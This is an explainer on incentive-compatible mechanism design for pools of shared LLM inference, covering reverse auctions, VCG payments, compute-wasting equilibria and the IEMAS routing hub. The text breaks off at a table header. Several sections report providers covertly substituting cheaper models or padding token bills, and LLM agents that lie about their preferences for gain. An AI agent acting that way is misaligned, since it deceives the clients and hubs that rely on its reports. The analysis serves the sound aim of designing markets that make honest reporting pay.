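# Truthful reporting by self-interested AI agents that share distributed LLM inference

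## What is a shared pool of LLM inference, and what would make honest reports pay?

Inference means running a trained large language model (LLM), which takes a prompt and generates an answer one token at a time. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and sellers of inference charge by the token. A company that trains a model usually sells inference on it. But many models have public weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), so anyone with suitable hardware can run them and serve other people's requests. A shared pool of inference is a market in which independent parties serve one another's requests and no single party owns all the machines.

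The parties are agents in the economist's sense, meaning that each acts in its own interest, and many are also agents in the newer sense of LLM programs that act for an owner. A client is an agent that submits requests, and a provider is an agent that serves them with a model it runs. One agent can be both. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) builds markets in which each agent buys a half-finished task from the previous agent, works on it and sells the result. Many designs also have a hub, an intermediary that collects reports, assigns requests to providers and computes payments.

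To assign requests well, a hub needs information about what each request is worth, what each provider would spend to serve it and how good that provider's answer would be. The hub can't observe these directly, so it has to rely on reports from agents, who may earn more by reporting falsely. Whether the pool works therefore depends on finding payments that make honest reports more profitable than false ones.

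### One request and what it costs

Suppose a client's coding assistant sends a prompt of 10,000 tokens, containing instructions, some files and a question. The provider handles it in two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. This keeps the arithmetic units of the graphics processor (GPU) busy, so arithmetic limits the speed of this phase. In decoding, the model produces the remaining tokens one at a time, and its speed is limited by memory bandwidth because the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token. The client waits through any queue and then prefill before the answer begins, and this delay is called the time to first token.

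During both phases the provider stores intermediate results for the text so far, so the model doesn't have to reprocess all of it at each step. This store is called the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", two quantities the model computes for each token), and it takes a lot of memory. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026), in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving*, calculated the memory use of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. The weights take roughly 16 GB. The cache takes another 128 KiB per token, so a prompt of 4,096 tokens fills 512 MiB, and at most 15 such requests fit at once. When the memory is full, the provider has to refuse the next request or make it wait.

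The provider can also keep the cache after the request that created it ends. If a later prompt opens with the same text, the provider can reuse the stored results and skip that part of prefill. It also needs to store the shared text's results only once, so when all prompts share 90% of their text, Anwar and Keshvadi's upper bound on the number of requests a machine can hold rises from 15 to 139. Both numbers are calculated from the model's dimensions and ignore overheads, so a real machine would hold fewer, but the assumed sharing is realistic. Anwar and Keshvadi cite measurements of agent and long-context workloads in which 85 to 97% of prompt tokens also occur in at least one other request.

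Sellers accordingly charge three different prices. For the V4-Pro model, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists peak-hour rates per million tokens of $0.044 for input already in the cache, $1.32 for new input and $3.96 for output; outside peak hours all three halve. The corresponding prices on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page are $0.20, $8 and $40. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *IEMAS*, a design for hubs that route requests among independently owned models, write the charge for one request as a sum:

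charge = (new input tokens × new-input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

At DeepSeek's peak prices, the 10,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer costs the client about $0.0037 if the provider already has 9,000 of the prompt tokens in its cache. If the provider has never handled this conversation, the same request costs $0.0152, roughly four times as much. The cache sits in one provider's memory, so the cheapest place to send a request depends on where the client sent the previous one.

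A client could hardly work out a provider's costs from these prices. *Tutti* (2026), a paper on keeping KV caches on solid-state drives, puts the saving from a cache hit at up to about 90% per token, while both price lists discount cached input by about 97%. The mismatch is much larger for output. *The Cost of Context* (2026) measured energy use in vLLM, a common serving engine, and found that at short context lengths one output token used about 850 times as much energy as an input token. The two sellers charge three and five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens. Energy is only part of a provider's costs, so the ratios need not match.

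The cost of serving a request also changes with load. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) models this cost as the price of machine time multiplied by the duration of a batch and divided by the number of requests in the batch. Serving more requests together lowers the cost of each one, but each client gets its tokens more slowly. The same request may be cheap for a provider at one moment and expensive an hour later, and an outsider can't directly observe which it is.

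### Who owns the machines, and who knows what

A loose version of such a market already exists. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, sent test questions through a public aggregator to competing providers of six open models. For the same model, the most expensive provider charged up to 8.8 times as much as the cheapest. Higher-priced providers tended to be faster but not more accurate, with a median rank correlation of 0.05 between price and accuracy. On a short test of multi-step mathematics, providers of the same Llama-3.3-70B model scored from 40% to 75%.

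The differences come from things each provider knows about itself. It may have compressed the model's weights to save memory, which can make its answers worse. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026, a separate team from the one behind IEMAS) lists hardware load, free capacity, electricity prices and local demand as factors that affect a provider's costs. Likewise, only the client knows what an answer is worth to it and how much less it would be worth a minute later.

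Having no central controller means that nobody in the pool can order a provider to serve a request or inspect its costs. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) made this a design principle of WWW.Serve, their peer-to-peer system. Providers there choose when to join, on what terms and with which machines, and they can decline a request even after the network selects them for it. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier decentralised systems that oversee providers closely and make them run every assigned request on a fixed set of software and hardware. They think profit-seeking GPU owners will not accept this, least of all from an overseer they have no reason to trust. A hub can still operate under these conditions, as long as it only makes offers.

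In a cluster with one owner, the scheduler can read the queue, free memory and cache contents of every machine, and no one profits from a false reading because all the machines belong to the same company. Scheduling is then an engineering problem, and it remains one when the machines have different owners who are willing to cooperate. *Parallax* (2025) describes a system that pools volunteers' GPUs under a scheduler, which places parts of a model on different machines and links them into working chains. The system deals with uneven hardware, slow connections and machines that drop out, but not with whether volunteers report their costs honestly. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate case, in which the users of a single provider bid for earlier places in its queue. The users' values are private, but the party running the auction also runs the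 machine. In an open pool, both the users and the machine owners have private information that they may misreport.

### The terms of mechanism design

Roughgarden (2016), in *Mechanism Design Basics*, calls mechanism design "the science of rule-making". A mechanism is a rule that uses agents' reports to assign requests and set payments. The agents know the rule beforehand and choose their reports accordingly, so predicting their reports requires some account of what they want.

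Agents are usually modeled as having quasilinear utility. In *Mechanism Design Basics*, Goldner (2023) defines a buyer's utility as its value minus its payment if it wins, and zero if it loses. A provider's utility is the payment it receives minus its cost. This model fits a firm with ready access to cash fairly well, but it is less accurate for an agent with a fixed budget because, as Harris and colleagues point out, a user who bids truthfully in every round may spend the whole budget too early.

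Social welfare is the total value of served requests to clients minus the total cost of serving them:

W = sum of (v<sub>j</sub> − c<sub>ij</sub>) over every request j that some provider i serves

Here v<sub>j</sub> is the value of request j and c<sub>ij</sub> is provider i's cost of serving it. Each request goes to at most one provider, and no provider takes more requests than it has room for. Payments do not appear in the formula because they move money between agents without changing the total. They affect welfare only by influencing what agents report, since a hub that works from false reports can pick the wrong assignment.

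A mechanism is truthful if an honest report is each agent's best choice whatever the others report. For a provider with true cost c, let u(b, r) be its utility when it reports b and the other agents report r. Truthfulness requires

u(c, r) ≥ u(b, r) for every c, b and r.

Economists call this property dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. It is useful in a pool that providers join and leave at will, because an agent can decide what to report without making assumptions about its rivals. Bayesian incentive compatibility, a weaker property, makes honesty the best choice on average, given the other agents' likely costs and values and assuming they report honestly too. An agent that misjudges the others, or expects them to lie, may then prefer a false report.

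Since agents are free to leave, a mechanism also needs individual rationality, so that no honest agent ends up worse off than if it had stayed out. It needs budget balance too, meaning that clients' payments cover what providers receive and nobody has to subsidise the market. A mechanism cannot always meet all of these requirements at once. For example, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, the standard way to combine truthful reports with the highest possible welfare, do not in general balance the budget.

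By the revelation principle, if any mechanism reaches an outcome through dominant strategies, a truthful mechanism can reach it too, so a designer loses nothing by considering only truthful mechanisms. The lecture notes *Algorithmic Game Theory, Summer 2015* (2015) prove this by constructing a new mechanism that takes each agent's true numbers and plays the agent's old strategy for it.

### A reverse auction with three providers

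A client has one request that three equally good providers could serve. Serving it costs 4 for provider A, 7 for provider B and 9 for provider C, and each provider knows only its own cost. The hub runs a reverse auction, in which sellers bid for the right to serve a buyer. Every provider submits a sealed report of its cost, the provider with the lowest report wins, and the client pays it the second-lowest reported cost. *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) proposed this pricing rule for both selling and buying. If all three report honestly, A wins, receives 7 and makes a profit of 3.

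If A reports 6 instead of 4, it still wins and still receives 7, because B's report sets the payment. If A reports 8, B gets the request and A loses its profit of 3. Reporting 1 gains A nothing, since it would also win by reporting 4. B can't gain by misreporting either, because to win it would have to report less than 4, and it would then receive 4 for work that costs it 7.

A does not need to know its rivals' costs to choose its best report. Let m be the lowest report among the other providers. A wins and earns m − 4 if it reports less than m, and loses and earns nothing if it reports more. So A wants to win when m is above 4 and lose when m is below 4, and an honest report of 4 achieves both. The table gives A's profit for four possible reports.

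| Lowest rival report (m) | A reports 2 | A reports 4 (honest) | A reports 6 | A reports 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In every row, A does at least as well with the honest report as with any other. A low report can hurt A, even though it did no harm in the original example. In the top row, where the rival is at 3, reporting 2 wins A a job at a loss.

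The 7 that A receives is its critical payment, the highest cost it could have reported and still won. A's report determines whether it wins, but not how much it is paid. If the client instead paid the winner whatever it had reported, an honest A would make no profit, so it would try to guess B's report and come in just below it. If A guessed too high, the request would go to B, and the pool would spend 7 on work that A could have done for 4. Gemp and colleagues had to train their agents to make this kind of guess for auctions in which the winner pays its own bid.

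The example depends heavily on the three providers being equally good. The providers that He and colleagues tested differed in quality, and a provider that cut its costs by degrading its model would win this auction with an honest report of its cost.

The client also pays extra for truthful reports, 7 for work that costs 4. Whether this is a bad bargain depends on what the client would pay otherwise. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) considers two providers that post prices of $0.06 and $0.07 per token and have costs of $0.01 and $0.04. A client choosing from the posted prices pays $0.06. A reverse second-price auction would lower that to $0.04, the losing provider's cost, which is still four times the winner's cost. In the paper's experiments with Llama and Qwen models, clients could pay less in the auction than at fixed prices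 when the providers' costs were close together, but they could pay more when one provider's costs were far below those of its nearest qualified rival.

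## What do agents gain by misreporting, and what does the pool lose?

An agent has a reason to misreport when a false report brings it more money, better service or more work than an honest one. The same lie can make money under one payment rule and lose it under another. The table sorts the misreports that matter in an inference pool by who makes them and what they distort.

| Who | What the agent distorts | What it hopes to gain | Kind |
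|---|---|---|---|
| Client | How much an answer is worth | Service when capacity is short | False statement |
| Client | How urgent the request is | An earlier place in the queue | False statement |
| Provider | Its cost | A higher payment | False statement |
| Provider | The quality of its answers | More requests | False statement |
| Provider | Its free capacity | Higher prices, or a choice of requests | False statement |
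| Provider | Which model it runs | Lower costs | Hidden action |
| Provider | How many tokens it bills | A larger bill | Hidden action |

Agents make these false statements about private facts before the hub assigns the request. A provider can also take a hidden action after it wins, and a payment rule that prevents false reports may not prevent this. In the second-price auction of the previous section, provider A truthfully reports its cost of 4 and receives 7, for a profit of 3. If it then serves the request from a compressed copy of the model at a cost of 2, its profit rises to 5.

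Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, write a provider's profit from a request as

profit = (price per token × tokens billed) − (cost per token × tokens generated)

The price is public, but the provider controls everything else. It can lower its cost per token by secretly running a smaller model, such as Qwen3-30B instead of Qwen3-235B, and it can bill for more tokens than the answer needed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* deals with model substitution. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 15 commercial services and flagged 7 for behaviour consistent with covertly lengthening answers.

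Hiding capacity is the least obvious item in the table, because a provider that hides a free machine gives up work, but it can raise the price of the work it keeps. Suppose there are two requests, and the hub pays winners the lowest losing report for each request. A can serve both at a cost of 4 each, B can serve one at 7, and C can serve one at 12. If A offers to serve both, it wins both at a price of 7 and earns 6. If it offers to serve only one, B serves the other, C's report sets the price at 12, and A earns 8. Serving the two requests then costs 3 more in total than it had to, even though every provider reported its costs truthfully.

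Designers often rule out some of these misreports by assumption. IEMAS, by Liu and colleagues, warns that independent providers may misstate their capabilities or serve requests selectively. Its incentive analysis nevertheless treats providers' costs as honest, on the ground that the hub can compute them from token counts. But the hub computes them using each provider's own token prices, which the provider can pad by any amount. In the workflow auction that Liu and colleagues designed, the amount of work is public, and a provider can misstate only its cost per unit.

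### Paying providers what they declare

Suppose the hub still picks the lowest declared cost but pays the winner that amount, which gives A a reason to guess B's report. Their true costs are again 4 and 7, and B reports honestly for now. If A declares 6.99, it wins and makes 2.99. The client pays more, but A does the work at the same cost as before, so the pool loses nothing. If A guesses that B's cost is about 9 and declares 8, B does the work at a cost of 7 instead of 4, and the pool loses 3 units of welfare.

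This can happen even when A makes no error of judgement. Say A knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 10. A declaration of b then wins with probability (10 − b)/6, so A's expected profit is

(b − 4)(10 − b)/6

which is highest at b = 7. A wins half the time and expects to earn 1.5 per request. In the other half B serves, at an average cost of 5.5, and the pool loses 1.5. That comes to 0.75 per request on average. A is right to take the gamble, and other people bear part of its cost.

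B would pad its declaration too. If both pad in the same way, the cheaper provider still declares less and serves the request, as it should. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) cites the corresponding result for buyers, that an auction where the winner pays its own bid loses no welfare when all bidders draw their values from the same distribution. When the distributions differ, one bidder may bid further below its value than another and lose to someone who values the item less. The loss can't exceed about 37% of the best possible welfare. *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* (2022) lowers this limit to 13.53% for bidders with independent values, and no lower limit holds in that case. These limits apply to buyers with private values and don't carry over directly to sellers with private costs.

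Some evidence suggests that LLM agents can find profitable lies. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents ranked the partners they wanted, and rules without payments matched them. Under the Boston mechanism, which settles first choices first and so rewards tactical rankings, agents that misreported got partners they liked better, partly at the expense of others. Under a second rule that is harder to manipulate, misreporting often left the agent worse off, even when a well-chosen lie should have worked. These agents had full information about everyone's preferences. Providers in an open pool would know much less about their rivals, so they would probably make more misjudgements like the declaration of 8.

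### When the pool loses

A false report can shift money between participants, but payments cancel out of social welfare. The report lowers welfare only if it changes who serves a request or whether anyone does.

Overstating a token count moves money from the client to the provider without changing the answer or the computing cost. The word "Damascus" can be one token or four ("Da", "ma", "s", "cus"), and a client who sees only the text can't tell which split the model produced. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* shows that charging by the token rewards a provider for reporting the longer split. A's declaration of 6.99 also only moves money, as long as the client is still willing to pay. If the answer is worth only 6 to the client, the client won't buy it, and the pool loses the 2 units of welfare that A could have produced at its true cost.

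Switching models and running needless computation are different, because they change the value of the answer or the cost of producing it. They can therefore lower welfare even when the same provider serves the request. If a provider secretly switches to a cheaper model, saving 2 but making the answer worth 3 less, the pool loses 1. If the answer were worth only 1 less, the pool would gain 1, but the client would still have been cheated. Needless computation raises the provider's costs instead. The provider spends resources on tokens that add little or nothing to the answer because it can charge for them.

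### Why providers compute too much

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies this last problem. Test-time compute is extra computation a model does while answering, such as writing a long chain of reasoning or producing several answers and picking one. It usually improves the answer, and the client pays for all the tokens.

The paper's opening example has two providers, each with a low and a high setting. The first reaches 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90% at $1. The second reaches 50% at $0.50 or 95% at $10. Both charge 25% more than their cost, and the client values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. The first provider is the client's best choice at either setting, so it can use the setting that earns it more.

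| First provider's setting | Value of answer | Cost | Price | Client's net value | Provider's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1.40 | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 | $1.15 |
| High | $1.80 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

It chooses the high setting. The client gets extra accuracy worth $0.40, but the provider spends $0.75 to produce it, so welfare falls by $0.35. This can happen even if nobody lies, since the client may know what it is getting and still have no better offer.

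In the general model, any number of providers each choose a compute level. A provider's profit is its share of the requests multiplied by its margin per request, which the model assumes grows with compute. Clients compare offers by quality minus price. If they always pick the best offer, the provider able to make the most attractive one serves everybody. It then raises its compute as far as it can while still making a better offer than its strongest rival ever could. Competition therefore limits wasted compute only at the point where clients would leave, and a provider with a larger lead over its rivals can waste more.

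Artola Velasco and colleagues also prove that if providers take turns changing their compute levels to earn more, they eventually reach a Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its own level alone. They measure the welfare lost at equilibrium with the price of anarchy, which is the highest welfare that any choice of compute levels could produce divided by the welfare in equilibrium, so a value of 1 means no loss.

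They estimated it in simulated markets built from measurements of real models. One market had nine providers, each with a different small Llama or Qwen model (0.5 to 8 billion parameters). Each model could generate between 1 and 64 answers to a question, then submit either the most common answer or the one a separate model scored highest. The other market had three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with compute levels defined by reasoning length. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and, for the nine non-reasoning models only, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They took token prices from a public list and inferred costs by assuming a 25% margin.

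When the scoring model picked the answer on GSM8K, the price of anarchy for the nine providers was 1.19, a welfare loss of 16%. For the three reasoning models, the inefficiency was only about 0.6%, measured on the 58.5% of answers that remained after removing those with almost no reasoning or more than 2,048 tokens.

The 16% also depends on how well clients choose. The simulated clients picked the better offer more often than the worse one, with a reliability taken from experiments on human players. With nearly perfect choosers, welfare in the same market rose from 5.8 to 7.2 thousandths of a dollar per question, against 7.3 under the paper's proposed auction. So most of the loss on this task arose because clients compared offers badly, which let providers make worse offers without losing as much business. Software clients might compare offers more reliably than people, but only if they can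 observe quality. On AIME, when the most common answer was submitted, a gap of about 8% remained even with nearly perfect choosers.

### An auction over price and quality

The proposed remedy is a reverse auction in which providers bid on quality as well as price. The client gives a platform (a hub, in the terms used here) a small sample of its questions. Each provider chooses a compute level, estimates the quality it can deliver on such questions, and bids that quality together with a price. The bid with the highest quality minus price wins, and the client pays

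payment = winner's quality − (runner-up's quality − runner-up's price)

The formula does not include the winner's own price. The winner's profit is its quality minus its cost, minus an amount that depends only on the runner-up's bid. It therefore does best to choose the compute level with the largest gap between quality and cost, which is also the best level for the pool, and to bid its true cost as its price. This holds whatever the other providers bid.

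In the two-provider example, the second provider's best honest bid is its low setting, which is worth $1.00 to the client and priced at $0.50, leaving the client $0.50. If the first provider bids its low setting, it receives $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90 and makes a profit of $0.65. Its high setting would bring in $1.30 but a profit of only $0.30, so it now prefers the low setting, and welfare returns to $1.15. The client ends up with $0.50, slightly less than the $0.55 it had in the wasteful market. The auction gives the client only what the runner-up offered, so when the runner-up is weak, most of the benefit goes to the winner.

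In the GSM8K simulations, clients did better under the auction with both sets of models, while providers earned less with one set and more with the other. Amounts are in thousandths of a dollar per question.

| Setting | Compute level | Price | Client's net value | Providers' profit | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, market | 16 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 5.8 |
| Nine models, auction | 2 | 0.32 | 7.1 | 0.18 | 7.3 |
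| Reasoning models, market | 4 | 0.18 | 7.1 | 0.04 | 7.1 |
| Reasoning models, auction | 4 | 0.30 | 7.3 | 0.12 | 7.4 |

With nine models, the auction raised welfare by 25%. This is more than the price of anarchy alone would suggest, because the auction also sends every request to the best provider, while clients choosing for themselves can make mistakes. Providers' profit fell by 28%, which gives them a reason to stay away, but Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest that clients would move to the platform first and providers would follow.

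All of this assumes that somebody can measure quality. In the basic auction, the platform takes the bid qualities as correct. In an extended version, it checks a sample of the winner's answers and uses the measured quality in the payment formula instead of the promised one. Suppose the second provider claims a quality of $2.00 for its low setting and wins. The platform measures $1.00 and subtracts the first provider's offer of $1.15, so the payment is −$0.15, which the provider owes the platform. The provider has also spent $0.50 on the work, so it loses $0.65 in total. Exaggerating quality is therefore unprofitable, provided that the platform can collect from providers that owe it money.

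The measurement must also be right on average, and clients, providers and the platform must agree on what it measures. The model further assumes that all clients value a given answer equally. Automatic checks may be good enough for code with tests or questions with known answers. Open-ended requests are harder to grade, and for them the auction can be only as reliable as the available grading methods.

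## How can payments make clients say truthfully what a request is worth?

In the auctions described so far, several providers competed for one client's request. In a busy pool, clients also compete with one another because there are more requests than free slots. Welfare is highest when the slots go where they produce the largest gain, but only the clients know what their requests are worth. They have a reason to exaggerate that value if the price is fixed, and to understate it if they must pay what they report. VCG payments remove both incentives. We assume for now that the hub knows what each provider spends on each request, since private costs make the problem harder.

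### Matching requests to providers

A request can be worth more at one provider than at another, because one answers better or faster. Let v<sub>ij</sub> be the value of request j when provider i serves it, and c<sub>ij</sub> the cost. The net value of the pair is

w<sub>ij</sub> = v<sub>ij</sub> − c<sub>ij</sub>

The hub wants the assignment with the largest total net value, given that provider i has room for at most B<sub>i</sub> requests at once.

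Suppose there are two providers with one free slot each. Serving any request costs S1 2 and S2 1. Clients A, B and C have one request each, with these values:

| Client | Value at S1 | Value at S2 | Net value at S1 | Net value at S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A greedy hub would take the pair with the highest net value, then the best pair that still fits. It would send A to S1 and B to S2, for a total of 8 + 3 = 11. Sending A to S2 and B to S1 gives a higher total, 5 + 7 = 12, because A's net value falls by 3 and B's rises by 4.

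With hundreds of requests, a hub can't compare every possible assignment, but it can treat the problem as a network flow. Each unit of flow represents one served request and runs from a source to that request, then to a provider, then to a sink. Each request can pass on at most one unit, and provider i at most B<sub>i</sub>. Sending a unit from request j to provider i has weight −w<sub>ij</sub>, so the flow with the lowest total weight is the assignment with the highest welfare.

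Min-cost max-flow algorithms for this problem can add one unit at a time, using the remaining route that adds the most value, and a route may redirect units placed earlier. In the example, the first unit takes A to S1 and adds 8. For the second unit, sending B to S2 would add 3, while sending B to S1 and moving A to S2 adds 7 − 8 + 5 = 4. The algorithm chooses the second option and reaches a total of 12. A greedy hub would not move A after placing it. The algorithm also doesn't have to split a request between providers, because a network of this shape with whole-number capacities always has a best flow made of whole units.

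Taking the "max" in the name literally can reduce welfare, because the algorithm would first serve as many requests as possible and only then minimize cost. Suppose request X has a net value of 10 at S2 and 1 at S1, while request Y has a net value of 1 at S2 and would lose money at S1. Serving both, with X at S1 and Y at S2, yields 2, but serving X alone at S2 yields 10. The hub can avoid this mistake by stopping when another unit of flow would add no welfare. It can also give every request a zero-cost route straight to the sink, which represents leaving it unserved.

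### What each client pays

Let W be the total net value of the best assignment, and W<sub>−j</sub> the best total the hub could reach if client j had stayed away. If provider i serves client j, the VCG payment is

payment<sub>j</sub> = c<sub>ij</sub> + [W<sub>−j</sub> − (W − w<sub>ij</sub>)]

The term W − w<sub>ij</sub> is what the other clients' requests contribute when j takes part. The bracketed expression is therefore the loss j causes the others by taking a slot, and j pays for it on top of the cost of its own request.

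Without A, the hub would send B to S1 and C to S2, for a total of 9. With A present, B contributes 7 and C contributes nothing, so A pays the cost of its own request plus the difference, 1 + (9 − 7) = 3. A's answer is worth 6, so A gains 3. Without B, A would move to S1 and C would take S2, for a total of 10. With B present, A contributes 5, so B pays 2 + (10 − 5) = 7 and gains 2. C gets no slot and pays nothing. If there were enough slots for every request to go to its best provider, the terms in parentheses would all be zero and each client would pay only the cost of its own request.

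A values S1's answer at 10 and might prefer S1 to being sent to S2. If it reports a value of 12 for S1, the hub calculates that putting A at S1 and B at S2 is worth 13, and chooses that assignment. The other clients now contribute only 3, which is 6 less than the 9 they could have had without A, so A pays 2 + 6 = 8. Its gain falls from 3 to 2, and actual welfare falls from 12 to 11, so A loses as much as the pool does. A smaller exaggeration, up to a report of 11, would have changed nothing.

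C would not gain by lying. To get into S2, it would have to report a value above 5 there and then pay 5 for an answer worth 3. C and the pool would each lose 2.

These losses match because of how the payment works. Suppose client j reports anything it likes and the hub chooses some assignment that places j at provider i. Subtracting the payment from j's true value gives

gain<sub>j</sub> = (v<sub>ij</sub> − c<sub>ij</sub>) + (other clients' reported net value) − W<sub>−j</sub>

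Client j can't influence W<sub>−j</sub>, because the hub computes it without j. The rest is the total net value of the assignment, counted with j's true value and the other clients' reports. If j reports honestly, the hub chooses the assignment that maximizes this total, so no other report can do better. This holds whether or not the other clients are honest, and also when the assignment leaves j unserved, in which case the first bracket is zero. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, explain that the payments identify a truthful agent's utility with the total welfare.

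An honest client j gains W − W<sub>−j</sub>, which can't be negative because the hub can always ignore j's request. VCG payments are therefore individually rational for clients as well as truthful.

### Why an almost optimal assignment is not enough

The proof fails if the hub finds an assignment that is only close to the best. Suppose the hub uses the greedy method both to assign requests and to work out what would happen without each client. If A reports truthfully, it gets S1, pays 8 and gains 2. If A instead reports that S1 is worth only 8 to it, the greedy hub assigns B to S1 first and A to S2. A then pays 3 and gains 3, which is 1 more than it gains by reporting truthfully.

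In this case the lie also raised welfare from 11 to 12, because it corrected the hub's mistake. Nisan and Ronen observe that under VCG payments, a client gains from a false report exactly when it leads the algorithm to a better outcome, as measured by that client's true values and everyone else's reports. However, A needs to know a lot about B to find the right lie, and B may be trying to do the same thing.

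Nisan and Ronen illustrate how a payment rule can encourage false bids with an auction that mistakenly sells to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would then do better by bidding just below Bob, Bob would in turn do better by bidding just below Alice, and the item may end up with Carol. No single bid is best for a bidder whatever the others do.

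They also prove that the problem is nearly universal in combinatorial auctions, where bidders can bid on bundles of items. If such an auction combines VCG payments with a suboptimal algorithm, it can be truthful only if it sometimes withholds an item from the only bidder who wants it.

In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could gain by lying in a simulated market for services that ran on shared machines in several places. The hub used a greedy algorithm with VCG payments, and the researchers searched a list of possible misreports for profitable ones. In one market, the machines formed a tree, so the groups of services that depended on them were either nested or separate. Greedy assignment is optimal under that structure, and the largest gain from lying was below 8 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, which is rounding error.

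Lovén and colleagues then added a single link, so that two machines each supported one service of their own and one in common. With this link, the greedy algorithm sometimes missed the optimum. They tried 20 combinations of agent numbers and capacity, and lying was profitable in exactly the 13 where the algorithm missed the optimum. With 90 agents at full capacity, the algorithm missed it in only 15.7% of rounds, but all ten simulation runs still contained a profitable lie.

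Searching for market prices instead was no safer. Even on the tree, agents could profit by lying to a market that adjusted its prices 15 times and then gave priority to those reporting the largest surplus. The share of runs with a profitable lie rose from 4% at full capacity to 94% at a tenth of that capacity. The best lie was usually to overstate values by 10 to 30%.

For a pool of inference providers, the danger depends on what each request needs. If each request needs one slot at one provider, the flow algorithm finds the exact optimum quickly. Placing requests is much harder when a workflow needs several providers at once or when a limit applies across providers. In Lovén and colleagues' tree market, a single token budget shared by two services in different domains made the greedy algorithm miss the optimum in 14.4% of rounds.

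Nisan and Ronen address such cases by letting agents appeal. Along with its honest report, an agent may give the hub a different set of reports to try. For example, agent A would report its true value of 10 for S1 and ask the hub to run the greedy method again as if A had reported 8. The hub then scores both assignments using the original reports and keeps the better one, which scores 12 rather than 11. A gets everything it would have gained by lying, so it has no need to lie. This guarantee is weaker than strict truthfulness because it depends on agents putting any lie they can think of into an appeal.

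### How IEMAS runs the auction

IEMAS, the design by Liu and colleagues, applies VCG matching to independently owned models. Its hub collects requests into small batches and closes a batch when it has, say, 16 requests or when the oldest has waited 10 milliseconds. Harris and colleagues also use VCG payments in their queue auction, but they leave the coordination of several machines for later work.

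The hub first estimates how much of each prompt every provider could reuse from its cache. It can't see the providers' caches, so it keeps a prefix ledger, which stores the last prompt it sent to each provider in each dialogue. When the dialogue continues, the hub measures how much of the new prompt, counting from the start, matches the stored one. If a provider reports that it reused nothing despite a long match, the hub deletes the entry, assuming the provider has cleared its cache.

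Next, the hub predicts the cost, latency and quality of every pairing of a request with a provider. Each provider has its own predictors, built from Hoeffding trees, which are decision trees that grow as examples arrive one by one. The predictors' inputs include prompt length, the turn number, the match from the ledger and how busy the provider is. After each request, the hub compares the prediction with the result and updates the trees.

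The hub uses these predictions to value each pairing, subtracts the predicted cost and discards pairs with a negative net value. A min-cost max-flow algorithm then matches the batch to the providers' free slots. Because the hub has discarded some pairs, the matching that serves the most requests may not produce the most welfare. The optimality theorem in IEMAS therefore holds only with one of the two safeguards that stop the algorithm from simply maximizing the number of requests served.

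Before sending out the requests, the hub computes the payments by removing one client at a time and solving the matching again. A batch of 16 requests therefore takes 17 solutions, counting the original. Liu and colleagues point out that a solver could save most of this work by starting from the original solution each time.

IEMAS pays each provider the cost of its work, and the hub keeps the rest of the client's payment. Liu and colleagues prove that the hub can't run a deficit this way. For each request, it keeps the amount in the bracket of the payment formula, which is never negative because removing one client can't reduce what the hub could achieve for the others. In the example, the clients pay 10, the providers receive 3 and the hub keeps 7. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hub could keep this surplus as a maintenance fee or pay it to providers as a reward for staying. If a provider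 is also a client, such a reward would return part of its own payment, and the truthfulness proof would no longer apply.

The budget theorem also depends on accurate cost predictions, because the hub sets payments before the work is done. When slots are plentiful, the hub keeps no surplus, so if a request costs more than predicted, either the hub or the provider has to cover the difference.

A provider can also inflate its costs on purpose. In the example, S1 could report a cost of 7 instead of 2 without changing the assignment or either client's payment, and it would collect 5 from the hub's surplus. In its abstract, IEMAS claims to guarantee truthful reports of capabilities. Providers make those reports, but the theorem behind the claim covers only clients' reports of their values.

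### Cost and speed in the tests

Liu and colleagues ran IEMAS on vLLM with small Llama and Qwen models, using two kinds of Nvidia GPU. They limited the models' memory so that providers would often have to clear their caches, as they might in an open network. The requests came from three datasets, CoQA (conversations with many turns), QuAC (long contexts) and HotpotQA (multi-step reasoning). They compared IEMAS with random routing and with four methods that learn which model suits which query. Costs are in the hub's own units, and delay is the time to first token in milliseconds.

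| Method | CoQA cost | CoQA delay | QuAC cost | QuAC delay | HotpotQA cost | HotpotQA delay |
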